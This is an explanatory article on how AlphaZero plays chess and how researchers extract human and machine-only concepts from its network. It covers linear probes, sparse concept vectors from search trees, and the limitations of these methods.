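# Chess and Go concepts learned from AlphaZero and other superhuman programs

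## How AlphaZero plays, and the human chess concepts found inside it

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. DeepMind, the London company that built it, presented it in December 2017. In chess it beat Stockfish, the computer champion of 2016, and strong players who studied its games found plans that contradicted conventional advice. This led to the question of whether people could learn more from the program than a list of good moves.

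Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford extracted patterns from AlphaZero's neural network that strong human players seemed not to use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in March 2025), they turned these patterns into puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions. The study builds on earlier research that found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, even though it had never been trained on human games.

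### Chess notation and a few chess ideas

Players write a square as a letter and a number. The letters a to h label the columns, called files, from White's left to White's right, and the numbers 1 to 8 run from White's side of the board to Black's. White's king starts on e1 and Black's on e8. Players write a move as the initial of the piece (K, Q, R, B, and N for the knight, since the king already has K) followed by the square it lands on. Pawn moves have no initial, so 1.e4 e5 means each side opened by pushing the pawn in front of its king two squares. Three dots stand in for White's half of the move, so 3...a6 is Black's third move. An x marks a capture and a plus sign marks a check. Castling is written 0-0 on the kingside (files e to h) and 0-0-0 on the queenside (files a to d).

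Material is the total worth of a side's pieces. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A player who gives up material on purpose makes a sacrifice. A side has space when its pawns are far enough forward to leave its pieces room behind them. Piece activity, which engine programmers call mobility, is roughly the number of useful squares the pieces can reach. A bishop shut in by its own pawns has little activity, even though it still counts as 3. King safety is how hard the king is to attack. Prophylaxis is play that stops the opponent's plan before it starts.

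Good players constantly trade these things off against each other, and much of what is unusual about AlphaZero is how it weighs them. In *AlphaZero*, an account for general readers, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) observed that the program seems to put less value on material and will sacrifice early for gains much later.

### One position, from input to move

The Ruy Lopez opening begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. White's bishop attacks the knight on c6, which guards Black's pawn on e5. Black can chase the bishop with 3...a6 or bring out the other knight with 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence. Many players today consider the two moves equally good.

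AlphaZero combines a policy-value network, which judges a position without looking ahead move by move, with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead. The network receives the board as a stack of 8×8 grids. Twelve grids show where the pieces stand, one for each kind of piece on each side. In this position, the grid for the opponent's bishops has a 1 on b5, a 1 on c1 and a 0 everywhere else. Two more grids record whether the position has occurred before. The stack holds these fourteen grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it. Since this game is only five half-moves old, two of the eight sets contain only zeros. Another seven grids hold castling rights, the side to move and two move counters. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this format, which has 8 × 14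 + 7 = 119 grids in total.

The grids then pass through the body of the network, which consists of 19 residual blocks in a row. A residual block computes a correction to the numbers it receives and adds the correction to them:

z_l = ReLU(z_{l−1} + g_l(z_{l−1}))

Here z_l is the list of numbers that block l outputs. The function g_l consists of two convolutions, small filters that combine each square with its immediate neighbours, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, 16,384 in all. Because the filters are so small, information takes several blocks to travel the length of a bishop's long diagonal.

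After the last block, the network splits into two heads. Schut and colleagues number the body as layers 1 to 19, the value head as 20 to 22 and the policy head as 23 and 24. (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier paper by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), lists 20 layers in the body, apparently because the count includes the initial convolution.) The value head outputs a number v between −1 and 1, the expected result for the player to move. The policy head outputs a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves (64 starting squares times 73 types of move from each), and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero.

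For the Ruy Lopez position these probabilities are on record. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the same work, trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and read off the policy head after a million training steps:

| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
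| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Each network strongly favours one move, but the favoured move differs between networks. McGrath and colleagues interpret this as support for the human view that neither reply is clearly better. It is also a reason not to treat a single AlphaZero network's preference as proof that a move is best.

The probabilities are where the search starts. MCTS builds a tree of positions, one simulation at a time. A simulation begins at the current position s and moves down the tree, at each point taking the move a with the highest value of

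Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

P(s,a) is the policy head's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have already gone through it, N(s) is the number that have gone through the position, and c is a constant. Q(s,a) is the average of the values found so far below that move. The rule is usually written this way, though Silver and colleagues describe it in words, as selecting moves with a low visit count, a high probability and a high average value. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, the program adds it to the tree, and the new value goes into the averages of every move on the path. One such path is a line, which the papers call a rollout.

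In Run 1, if Q is ignored, the search picks the move with the highest P/(1 + N), because the factor c·√N(s) is the same for every move. This figure starts at 0.892 for 3...a6 and at 0.055 for 3...Nf6. After sixteen visits to 3...a6, its figure has dropped to 0.892/17, about 0.052, so the seventeenth simulation goes to 3...Nf6. From then on, the average values, Q, matter too. If the lines after 3...Nf6 keep returning better values, the search spends more and more of its visits there, and the low starting probability only delays the move.

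In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move. In a match, it plays the move with the most visits. In run 1 this is most likely 3...a6, because training has fitted the network to the results of its own searches. The search can also move away from an early candidate. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues followed one search tree from a hundred simulations to a million in a game against Stockfish. AlphaZero considered 30.c6 but eventually played 30.d5.

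Stockfish at that time combined human-written evaluation rules with alpha-beta search, which passes the value of the best line back up the tree. In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues point out that such a search also passes up the worst evaluation errors, whereas averaging over many positions, as AlphaZero does, lets errors partly cancel. AlphaZero could therefore get by with searching far fewer positions, about 60,000 a second against Stockfish's 60 million.

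### Self-play and Elo ratings

The network's parameters start out random, and so does its play. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game with the help of the search and stores two things for every position: the distribution of visits over moves, written π, and the final result z, which is −1, 0 or 1. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference moves the value v towards the game's actual result, the logarithm moves the policy **p** towards the search's distribution, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and the better network improves the next round of searches. Training for chess took about nine hours and 44 million games, generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits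 AlphaZero with being the first program both general and strong, because it used one architecture for three games that earlier programmers had approached separately.

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where only differences count. If A has the rating R_A and B the rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

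Players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 75 points raises it to 0.61, and a lead of 400 points to 0.91. Two papers on AlphaZero differ from this, apparently by mistake. The 2017 paper prints the formula with the natural exponential in place of the power of ten, which would give 0.73 for a 400-point lead, and Schut and colleagues give 0.68 for a 75-point lead.

In the full 2018 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its score of 57.5 per cent corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. Draws are so common at this level that rating differences stay small.

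The gap between programs and human players is much larger, but its exact size is unknown because engines and grandmasters rarely meet in rated games, so each group's ratings come from games within the group. Engine testers' rating lists place the top programs several hundred points above the best humans. Under the Elo formula, a human rated 400 points below a program would score an average of 0.09 points per game, and one rated 800 points below would score 0.01.

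### Latent representations and linear probes

Nothing in the training requires the network to form a concept of king safety or space. Finding out whether it did so anyway means examining the numbers it computes between the input and the two heads.

The 16,384 numbers that a block outputs for a position are that layer's latent representation of it, and can be thought of as the coordinates of a point. If there were only two numbers, each position would be a dot on a sheet of paper. Suppose the positions where the player to move has both bishops lay mostly at the upper right, and the others mostly at the lower left. Then an arrow to the upper right would represent "has both bishops", and one could tell whether a new position has them by checking how far along the arrow its dot lies. A concept vector is such an arrow in a space of 16,384 dimensions.

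A linear probe is the tool that measures it. It multiplies each number in the latent representation **z** by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

g(**z**) = **w** · **z** + b

Researchers fit the weights **w** on positions where they know the right answer, then test the probe on new positions. The network stays fixed. If the probe predicts well, the concept can be read from that layer with a weighted sum. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one might itself compute the concept from the raw position, which would reveal nothing about the network.

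The board already determines whether a side has both bishops, and the network's layers cannot add information about the position. A layer can only put the information into a form that a simple probe can read, and a rising probe score measures how far it has done so.

### The human concepts that McGrath and colleagues found

McGrath and colleagues treated a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, which computes separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and other features before adding them into a total. They also added 116 concepts of their own, including pins, forks, open files that both sides contest, and features of the pawn structure. They drew positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive, fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. A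 penalty on the weights pushed most of them to zero, so each probe used only a small part of the layer.

For concepts with a range of values, the score was the coefficient of determination, r², which is 1 when the probe predicts perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always answering with the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled the accuracy so that random guessing scores 0. They repeated the procedure for every layer and for many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. They then plotted the scores by concept, point in training and depth in what they call what-when-where plots. Probes on the bare input and on an untrained network served as baselines. As a control, they also tested probes on a target of random numbers, where the probes scored zero.

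Early in training, the probe scores were low nearly everywhere. Around step 32,000 of a million, they began to rise for many concepts at once. In the trained network, they typically rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off. From 64,000 steps onwards, Stockfish's total score could be predicted after ten layers with an r² above 0.75, which is high for a program trained without Stockfish's rules. Whether the opponent threatens mate in one became steadily easier to predict through the whole network, so the network does some lookahead, of at least one move, before the search begins.

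Probes often predicted pawn concepts poorly. Stockfish's material score was easy to read in the middle of the network but became harder to read in the later layers after 100,000 training steps, which agrees with human analysts' earlier comments that AlphaZero treats material loosely. The most extreme errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score included twelve positions that the probe rated better for White than Stockfish did, and in all twelve Black's queen could be captured. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the difference in search. Stockfish extends its search through a sequence of captures, so its evaluation function can ignore a hanging queen, while AlphaZero's network has to account for one.

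A concept can be readable from the network's activations without affecting its evaluation of a position. For better evidence of which concepts do affect it, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value head's output from a handful of concepts. Using only the differences in piece numbers, they recovered piece weights that were close to the conventional values after 128,000 training steps. When they used broader concepts, material and space had measurable weight by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to have weight after 8,000 steps, but their weights grew substantially only from 32,000. Opening play changed at about the same time. At 25,000 steps, the network gave Black's twenty replies to 1.e4 almost equal probability, and by 60,000 it put 80 per cent on four standard replies.

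AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, whereas those of human players became more varied over the centuries. The earliest recorded human games overwhelmingly begin with 1.e4, and the entropy of the first move later rose from 0.33 bits to 1.87. AlphaZero began with every first move about equally likely, at 4.32 bits, and narrowed to 2.86.

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the paper, reviewed games between versions of AlphaZero saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. In his view, the earliest version had a crude grasp of material and lost by making bad exchanges. The 32,000-step version understood material but underestimated attacks on its king. By 64,000 steps king safety was much better, and by 128,000 the program could accept a sacrifice, defend accurately and win with the extra material. The match scores agree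 with his ranking (the 32,000-step version won all 100 games against its predecessor), though the paper's figures for the last pairing, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, add up to 80 games instead of 100. One player's impressions are weak evidence alone, but Kramnik formed his before seeing any of the other results, and the probes found the same order, with material first, then king safety and attack.

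### What a probe score can and cannot establish

In the longer preprint's section on the method's weaknesses, McGrath and colleagues stress that a probe finds a correlation. The network might contain something else that accompanies king safety in nearly all positions, and the probe would score just as well. Testing on new positions does not tell the two apart, since the companion feature turns up there too.

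The obvious remedy is to change the concept and observe how the network responds, but this is difficult because chess concepts are interdependent. Suppose a queen is under attack while shielding its own king from a rook. Moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so one cannot change whether the queen can be captured without changing something else about the position. One could instead alter the numbers inside the network, but this could create a state that no real position would produce and that the later layers cannot handle sensibly.

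Low scores are ambiguous too. If one group of numbers in the network is high at whatever square holds a queen in danger, all the information is there, but a probe limited to a few weights will cover only the squares where queens are most often in danger. For a concept like threats, the network may also represent the threats but value them differently from Stockfish. Stockfish 8 is an arbitrary standard, since another engine or a grandmaster would score the same position differently. There is also no r² value above which a concept counts as present. McGrath and colleagues trust sudden jumps during training more than any single score, which seems right because the probe and the positions stay the same between checkpoints and only the network changes.

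### Later studies of chess networks

Other researchers applied similar methods to other programs. At about the same time as the chess study, Forde and colleagues examined a version of AlphaZero for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. They looked at whether the network used its concepts as well as whether it represented them. In 2023, Pálsson and Björnsson probed the neural network that had by then been added to Stockfish.

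Much of the later work concerns Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Its newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models, and they treat each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a word, so researchers can follow information from square to square. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) asked whether the policy network looks ahead to future moves even with the search switched off, or only uses rules of thumb about the current position, such as the geometric pattern of a knight attacking two pieces at once. They found evidence of look-ahead in certain positions.

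A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), examined a Leela network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It uses activation patching, in which researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, transfer some of the internal values from one run to the other, and see whether the chosen move changes. This required a version of Leela that takes only the current board as input, because it is awkward to alter a whole history of positions consistently.

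Patching partly addresses the concern about correlation, because researchers change something inside the network and observe the effect. The concern about unnatural internal states remains. The look-ahead results also suggest that the network does some calculation itself, as well as supplying intuition for the search. McGrath and colleagues had already seen a one-move version of this look-ahead.

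Other studies look for directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the data and rebuilds each latent representation from a few of them. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the method that Schut and colleagues used to find concepts in AlphaZero's plans. It describes a variant for Leela that favours directions that differ between latent representations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies related tools to the attention layers and the other layers of a chess transformer. Three chess players scored features from 1 to 5 for consistency and complexity, without knowing which came from the new tools and which were ordinary neurons. The study sorts features into kinds such as captures, piece movements, spatial relations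 and complex tactics.

A chess player could have listed all these concepts beforehand. Linear probes can only test for concepts like these, because someone must first understand a concept clearly enough to write a function that labels thousands of positions. If AlphaZero relied on an idea that no player had ever named, it would not appear in any of McGrath and colleagues' what-when-where plots. Their probe scores mostly levelled off by layer ten, which suggested to them that their list of concepts covered only the earlier part of the network. Methods without labels don't require concepts to be defined in advance, but a person still has to look at the positions that activate a feature and recognise what they share. When McGrath and colleagues broke the latent representations into factors without using labels, most of the factors in the later layers remained unexplained.

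## Concepts only the machine has, and how they are extracted

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that no one has described by using AlphaZero's own choices in place of labels. When the program searches a position, it chooses one line of play and rejects others. Any reason for the choice should appear as a difference between the network's latent representations along the chosen line and those along a rejected one. The method looks for the simplest direction in the latent space that accounts for this difference.

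*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) changes one of the formulas from its 2023 preprint, and its main text omits several numerical settings that the preprint gives in its appendix.

### What counts as a concept

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. Knowledge is information that helps to solve a task, and a unit is minimal, with everything irrelevant removed. In their example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can find the beak on a bird they have never seen, without needing to know anything about feathers.

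Schut and colleagues define a concept by whether one agent can pass it on to another, and whether the second agent then does better at the task. Chess suits this test because one can count how often a learner finds the right move. The test also ties a concept to its task, so a true fact about bishops that never affected the choice of a move would not qualify. Under this definition, a concept does not need a name or even need to be something a person could understand. Some researchers instead define concepts as features that people understand, which would rule out machine-only concepts.

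Mathematically, a concept c is a vector **v** with one weight for each number in a layer's latent representation. To keep the concept minimal, the optimisation looks for the vector with the smallest total weight. It cannot measure usefulness, so Schut and colleagues check that afterwards by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept.

Small total weight is only a stand-in for minimal information. By this measure, a simple idea would look complicated if the network spread it over thousands of numbers, and several unrelated facts would look simple if they happened to share one number.

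### What humans know and what the machine knows

Schut and colleagues write H for the concepts and related abilities that humans have, and M for those the machine has. The overlap, M∩H, contains ideas such as material and king safety, which McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero's network. Schut and colleagues argue that most research on the inner workings of neural networks stays in this overlap because it starts from human concepts and checks whether the machine has them. Players who study AlphaZero's games by hand also tend to notice the patterns they already have words for.

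Some knowledge used in competitive play may belong to H−M, the set of things only humans know. A grandmaster may choose a line because the opponent is tired or short of time. Such knowledge is of no use to AlphaZero, which was trained to play the best moves against itself.

Finding M−H, the machine-only concepts, requires an estimate of H, the human knowledge. Chess suits this well because players have recorded their games for centuries. Schut and colleagues use a sample of grandmaster games, which is a reasonable approximation, but ideas that players rarely get to use, or have considered and rejected, will be scarce in it. H is also the knowledge of a whole community, so when one grandmaster fails to find a move, another may still know the idea behind it.

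### Three reasons why a machine finds a move that people miss

A program can be stronger than people because it computes more, reasons in new ways about things people already know, or knows something they don't. Schut and colleagues define superhuman knowledge broadly, including the last two but not raw computation. A move that no strong human would play could come from any of the three.

Endgame tablebases are the clearest case of perfect play produced by computation alone. These databases record whether each position with up to seven pieces is a win, draw or loss, and some of the wins take hundreds of moves. Programmers built them by working backwards from checkmate. The standard ones also store a distance, such as the number of moves to mate or to the next capture or pawn move, but nothing else that explains why a move is good. Grandmasters often can't explain the moves, but that doesn't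 mean an undiscovered idea lies behind them.

When people talk about learning from AlphaZero, they mean something closer to weighing familiar ideas differently. Players have long known that a pawn can be worth giving up for active pieces, but AlphaZero gives it up in positions where most players would keep it. A student would already know the terms in the explanation and would learn when to apply the idea.

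A concept unknown to humans would be a feature of positions that affects the result but that players had never identified. Schut and colleagues give move 37 as their main example of M−H, the knowledge that machines have and humans lack. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, played the move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It surprised Lee and the commentators, which shows that it was unusual, but a familiar idea in an unfamiliar place could have surprised them just as much.

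One of the study's puzzles has the same ambiguity. White can put a bishop on e3 at once, as a human would. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black's pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn on h6 makes a later queen sacrifice work. Chess players have long known the idea of provoking a weakness. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, argues from this puzzle that grandmasters often know the concept but miss the move, because they overlook a critical reply in the variations or misjudge which of several ideas matters most. On this view, AlphaZero's advantage in the puzzle comes mostly from computation and partly from weighing known ideas differently.

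Schut and colleagues partly agree. They accept that the general idea is old, and they suspect that humans and AlphaZero differ mainly in how they connect concepts to positions. Human players have habits about which concepts apply to a position, and AlphaZero applies them differently. The claim that AlphaZero weights known concepts differently is easier to defend than the claim that it has ideas no human ever had. Asking grandmasters which moves they considered and why they rejected them could help separate differences in weighting from errors in calculation. A player who considered Bg5 and dismissed it weighed the idea differently from AlphaZero, while one who chose it for the right reason but went wrong six moves later miscalculated.

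The extraction method starts from AlphaZero's ranking of one line above another, whatever the source of that ranking.

### From a search to a set of inequalities

Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero has plans. They define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that serves one or more concepts, where "deliberate" means that there is an underlying reason. The ultimate goal of every plan is to win or draw, with smaller goals along the way, such as capturing a particular piece or controlling more of the board. The method also relies on the assumption that plans in similar positions share these smaller goals. Otherwise, there would be no reason to expect a vector found in one position to apply in another.

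The researchers developed their own method partly because common tools are poorly suited to AlphaZero. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, but they usually require continuous inputs, and most of AlphaZero's input is zeros and ones. The researchers also wanted to explain the moves that come out of the search, and a tool that examined only the network would have left the search out.

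The procedure for one concept vector runs as follows.

1. Take a position from AlphaZero's games. The researchers use positions where two versions of the program, one slightly weaker than the other, disagree about the best move.
2. Run MCTS and keep the line that AlphaZero chooses, T positions deep. In the preprint, T is 5 or 10.
3. Take a line from the same search tree that AlphaZero rejected, because it had a lower value or fewer visits. If the two lines are nearly equal, discard the pair.
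4. Run the positions of both lines through the network and record the latent representations at one layer. The study uses layer 19, at the end of the network's body, and layer 23, in the policy head.
5. Find the sparsest vector that gives the chosen line a score at least as high as the rejected line at every depth.

Step 3 matters because a choice between two equally good lines is arbitrary, and a method that looks for a reason behind it would be fitting noise. According to the preprint, the two lines should differ by at least 0.20 in value and/or by 10 per cent in visits. AlphaZero's values run from −1 to 1, so a gap of 0.20 is a tenth of a point per game. From an even position, that is about the advantage of a 70-point Elo lead. For one of the test sets of human concepts, the preprint requires both gaps. The main text of the PNAS version gives no thresholds and drops a pair only when the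 two lines are similar in both value and visits.

Write **z**ₜ⁺ for the latent representation of the position at depth t on the chosen line and **z**ₜ⁻ for its counterpart on the rejected line. Step 5 is then the problem

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for all t ≤ T

The L1 norm ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimising it tends to give a sparse solution, with most weights exactly zero. The problem is convex, so any solution that cannot be improved by a small change is the best overall. Standard software solves such problems reliably, and the researchers used the cvxpy package.

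A concept found in this way is dynamic, because it belongs to a sequence of positions. A static concept belongs to a single position, as "White has both bishops" does. Schut and colleagues use static concepts with human labels only to check that the method works. In the preprint, the constraint for them compares positions in pairs, one with the concept and one without:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ for each pair

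The PNAS version instead gives the example **v** · **z** ≥ 0 for each position known to contain the concept. This constraint is much weaker. The latent representations have passed through ReLU and contain no negative numbers, so any vector without negative weights satisfies it for every position, with or without the concept. The paired version at least requires a vector that separates positions with the concept from those without it.

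### Active and prophylactic plans

A plan can aim to bring something about or to prevent it. Schut and colleagues call a plan active when the chosen line increases a concept, such as piece activity. They call it prophylactic when the chosen line avoids an increase, for example by not losing a piece that the rejected line would lose. For a prophylactic plan, they reverse the inequality:

**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≤ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for all t ≤ T

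Chess players have long distinguished active from prophylactic play, but the two optimization problems differ only in the direction of an inequality. Reversing the inequality is the same as changing the sign of **v**, which leaves the L1 norm unchanged, so if **v** is the best vector for the active problem, −**v** is the best vector for the prophylactic one. The same search tree can therefore mean either that AlphaZero sought something or that it avoided the opposite, and someone has to look at the positions to decide which description fits.

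AlphaZero's input always describes the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the viewpoint switches after every half-move. Another variant, for concepts that matter only to the side carrying out the plan, applies the inequality only at every second depth.

### A small example with two numbers

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the two lines were two positions deep.

| Depth | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
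|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

The vector has to score the chosen line higher at both depths, so its dot product with each difference must be positive. The method requires a product of at least 1, a threshold called the margin. With **v** = (a, b), the conditions are 2a − b ≥ 1 and 2a + b ≥ 1. Adding them gives 4a ≥ 2, so a ≥ 0.5. The smallest vector that meets both conditions is (0.5, 0), with an L1 norm of 0.5. It scores the chosen line 1.5 against 0.5 at the first depth and 2 against 1 at the second. The chosen line was higher in the first number at both depths. It was higher in the second number at only one depth and lower at the other, so that number gets zero weight. A different positive margin would change the vector's length but not its direction.

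Without a margin, shrinking the vector never breaks the inequalities. The vectors (0.25, 0) and (0.125, 0) satisfy them, and so does (0, 0), where both sides of each inequality are zero. Since (0, 0) has the smallest possible norm, it is the exact solution of the problem as the preprint prints it. The PNAS version describes the score on the chosen line as higher, but its formulas also use ≥ without a margin. Schut and colleagues obtained nonzero vectors, so their software must have used an additional condition, such as a margin or a fixed length.

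AlphaZero's search tree contains many rejected lines, and the method uses several of them. Some branch off at the starting position and others a few moves down the chosen line. In the example, suppose another rejected line gave the difference (−1, 3). The vector (0.5, 0) now fails, because its product with this difference is −0.5. The new best vector is (0.8, 0.6), which uses both numbers. Each added line rules out some vectors that fitted the earlier ones by accident. With branching lines the problem becomes

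minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ,ⱼ⁻ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

where j is the depth at which the rejected line starts. Schut and colleagues set T̃ to T − 5, so that every rejected line is long enough to compare.

Even so, there are few constraints. With T = 5 and one rejected line, there are five inequalities. With T = 10 and one rejected line from each branching point, there are at most 45, because two lines share every position before they separate. Layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, and in a space that large the differences are very unlikely to contradict one another. As long as they don't, some vector will satisfy all the inequalities, even if AlphaZero had no reason for its choice. Linear programming also guarantees that, if the inequalities require a margin, one of the best vectors has no more non-zero weights than there are inequalities, so five inequalities never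 need more than five of the 16,384 numbers.

Finding a vector for one position is therefore almost no evidence of a concept; support for one has to come from other positions. Schut and colleagues report that many of their vectors represent known ideas or apply to only a single position, and they filter the candidates afterwards for usefulness and novelty.

### What else separates chosen from rejected lines

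*Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a LessWrong post, groups the method with other techniques that use contrast pairs. Researchers give a network two inputs that differ in one respect and look for a direction that separates the resulting activations. Zou and colleagues did this with language models in 2023 and called it representation engineering. The post also cites Collin Burns's argument that such methods should keep working on systems with superhuman abilities.

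All such techniques can pick up any other difference between the two members of a pair instead of the intended concept. In chess, one obvious difference is that AlphaZero rates the chosen line as better. A direction in layer 19 that simply tracked how well the player was doing would tend to satisfy the inequalities at every second depth for almost any position. The method could then return the network's general evaluation as if it were a concept.

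The researchers' later checks offer some protection against a vector that only means "this is going well." Such a vector would fit nearly all of AlphaZero's positions, so puzzles chosen with it would be little better for teaching than random ones. The teachability test compares each concept's puzzles with random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it should expose the problem.

### Tests on concepts that already have names

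Before looking for unknown concepts, Schut and colleagues tested the method on known ones. They used positions with and without a given type of piece, positions labelled with Stockfish's evaluation features, positions from different openings, and the strategic test suite. Engine developers test programs on this suite, which groups positions by strategic theme and gives recommended moves for each position. They found a vector for each concept using part of the data, then measured constraint satisfaction, the share of the inequalities that still held, on the rest.

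At layer 19, the concept vectors got 0.99 of the paired comparisons right for pieces, 0.76 for Stockfish's concepts and 0.92 for the strategic test suite. A random vector would get about half right, because it is as likely to be drawn as its negative, and exactly one of the two gets any given comparison right.

Piece presence is an easy case because the input encodes it directly. The figure for Stockfish's concepts may be lower because of the labels. Mobility, for example, is a quantity, so any cutoff between positions that have it and positions that lack it is somewhat arbitrary. The figure for the strategic test suite is higher than one might expect for such vague themes. Its constraints compare good lines with bad ones, and the preprint requires a clear gap between them in both value and visits, so a direction that tracked the general evaluation could score well on any theme. The figure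 is therefore stronger evidence that the vectors generalize to new positions than that each vector is specific to its theme.

On the strategic test suite, about 10 to 25 examples per concept were enough for the method, whereas McGrath and colleagues fitted each of their probes on up to 100,000 positions. The preference for sparse vectors helps reduce the data needed, because it rules out the great majority of candidates before any examples are used.

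These tests support the optimisation, but they leave out the hardest part of discovery. They use labelled concepts, for which a person has already gathered positions that have something in common. When the concept is unknown, the method starts from the search tree of one position, and no one knows whether the plan there has anything in common with plans elsewhere.

### The amplification experiment

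A vector can separate positions perfectly even if AlphaZero makes no use of it, and the same is true of linear probes. To test for use, researchers can intervene. They take the latent representation of a position, add some amount of the concept vector, and let the remaining layers compute the policy from the altered numbers. In its simplest form, this is

**z**′ = **z** + α**v**

where α sets the strength. In the two-number example, adding 4 times (0.5, 0) to the position (3, 1) gives (5, 1) and raises its concept score from 1.5 to 2.5. If the concept matters to the network, its choice of move should shift in a way that fits the concept.

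The preprint by Schut and colleagues reports an experiment of this kind, which they call amplification, on the strategic test suite alone. The suite is a sensible choice because its recommended moves can be compared with the altered policy. McGrath and colleagues pointed out that changing the numbers inside a network may create a state that no real position produces, and this difficulty applies here too.

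The strategic test suite contains human concepts. The preprint reports no amplification results for the newly discovered concepts, and neither does the main text of the PNAS version, which mentions only that the researchers verified the method on concepts with known labels and refers to the supplement for details. The causal evidence therefore covers concepts that humans and the machine share (M∩H), while the study's main claim concerns concepts that only the machine has (M−H).

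How serious this is depends on the claim. If the aim is to find puzzles that teach grandmasters something, the vector only serves to group positions, which may be useful whether or not AlphaZero relies on that direction. But Schut and colleagues also write that the same vector "motivates" the plan in each of a concept's example positions. This is a claim about why AlphaZero plays as it does, and supporting it would require an intervention on the new vectors. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), treats the two questions separately. It describes four successive stages, in which researchers decide what an explanation should provide, locate the concepts, verify that they influence the model's behaviour, and translate them for people.

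### Does a concept have to be a direction?

Like linear probes, the method assumes that a concept is a fixed direction in the latent space. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but they note that linear methods have extracted complex concepts from many kinds of network. They say linear vectors were enough for their purpose, though the method may have missed concepts that take another form.

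This is a good reply to the objection that the method misses some concepts, because the study needs only some machine-only concepts to exist and doesn't claim to list them all. The reply is less convincing for concepts that look linear only over a small range. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, another LessWrong post, largely reproduces an earlier finding about quantities that vary continuously in a language model. The direction a probe learns turns gradually as the quantity changes, and a probe trained at one value works only near that value. If AlphaZero's network represented, say, the strength of an attack along a curve like this, a vector from one position would work only in closely similar positions. The researchers would see a concept that did not generalise and discard it.

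In her thesis, Schut tested other assumptions on image networks. She used Elements, a set of artificial pictures of coloured shapes in which she could control how often features occurred together. When red and triangular shapes occurred together more often, the similarity between concept directions changed, and entangled directions raised the score for how much the network relied on redness to recognise striped triangles. Entanglement is a serious possibility in chess too, where space, activity and attacking chances usually increase together.

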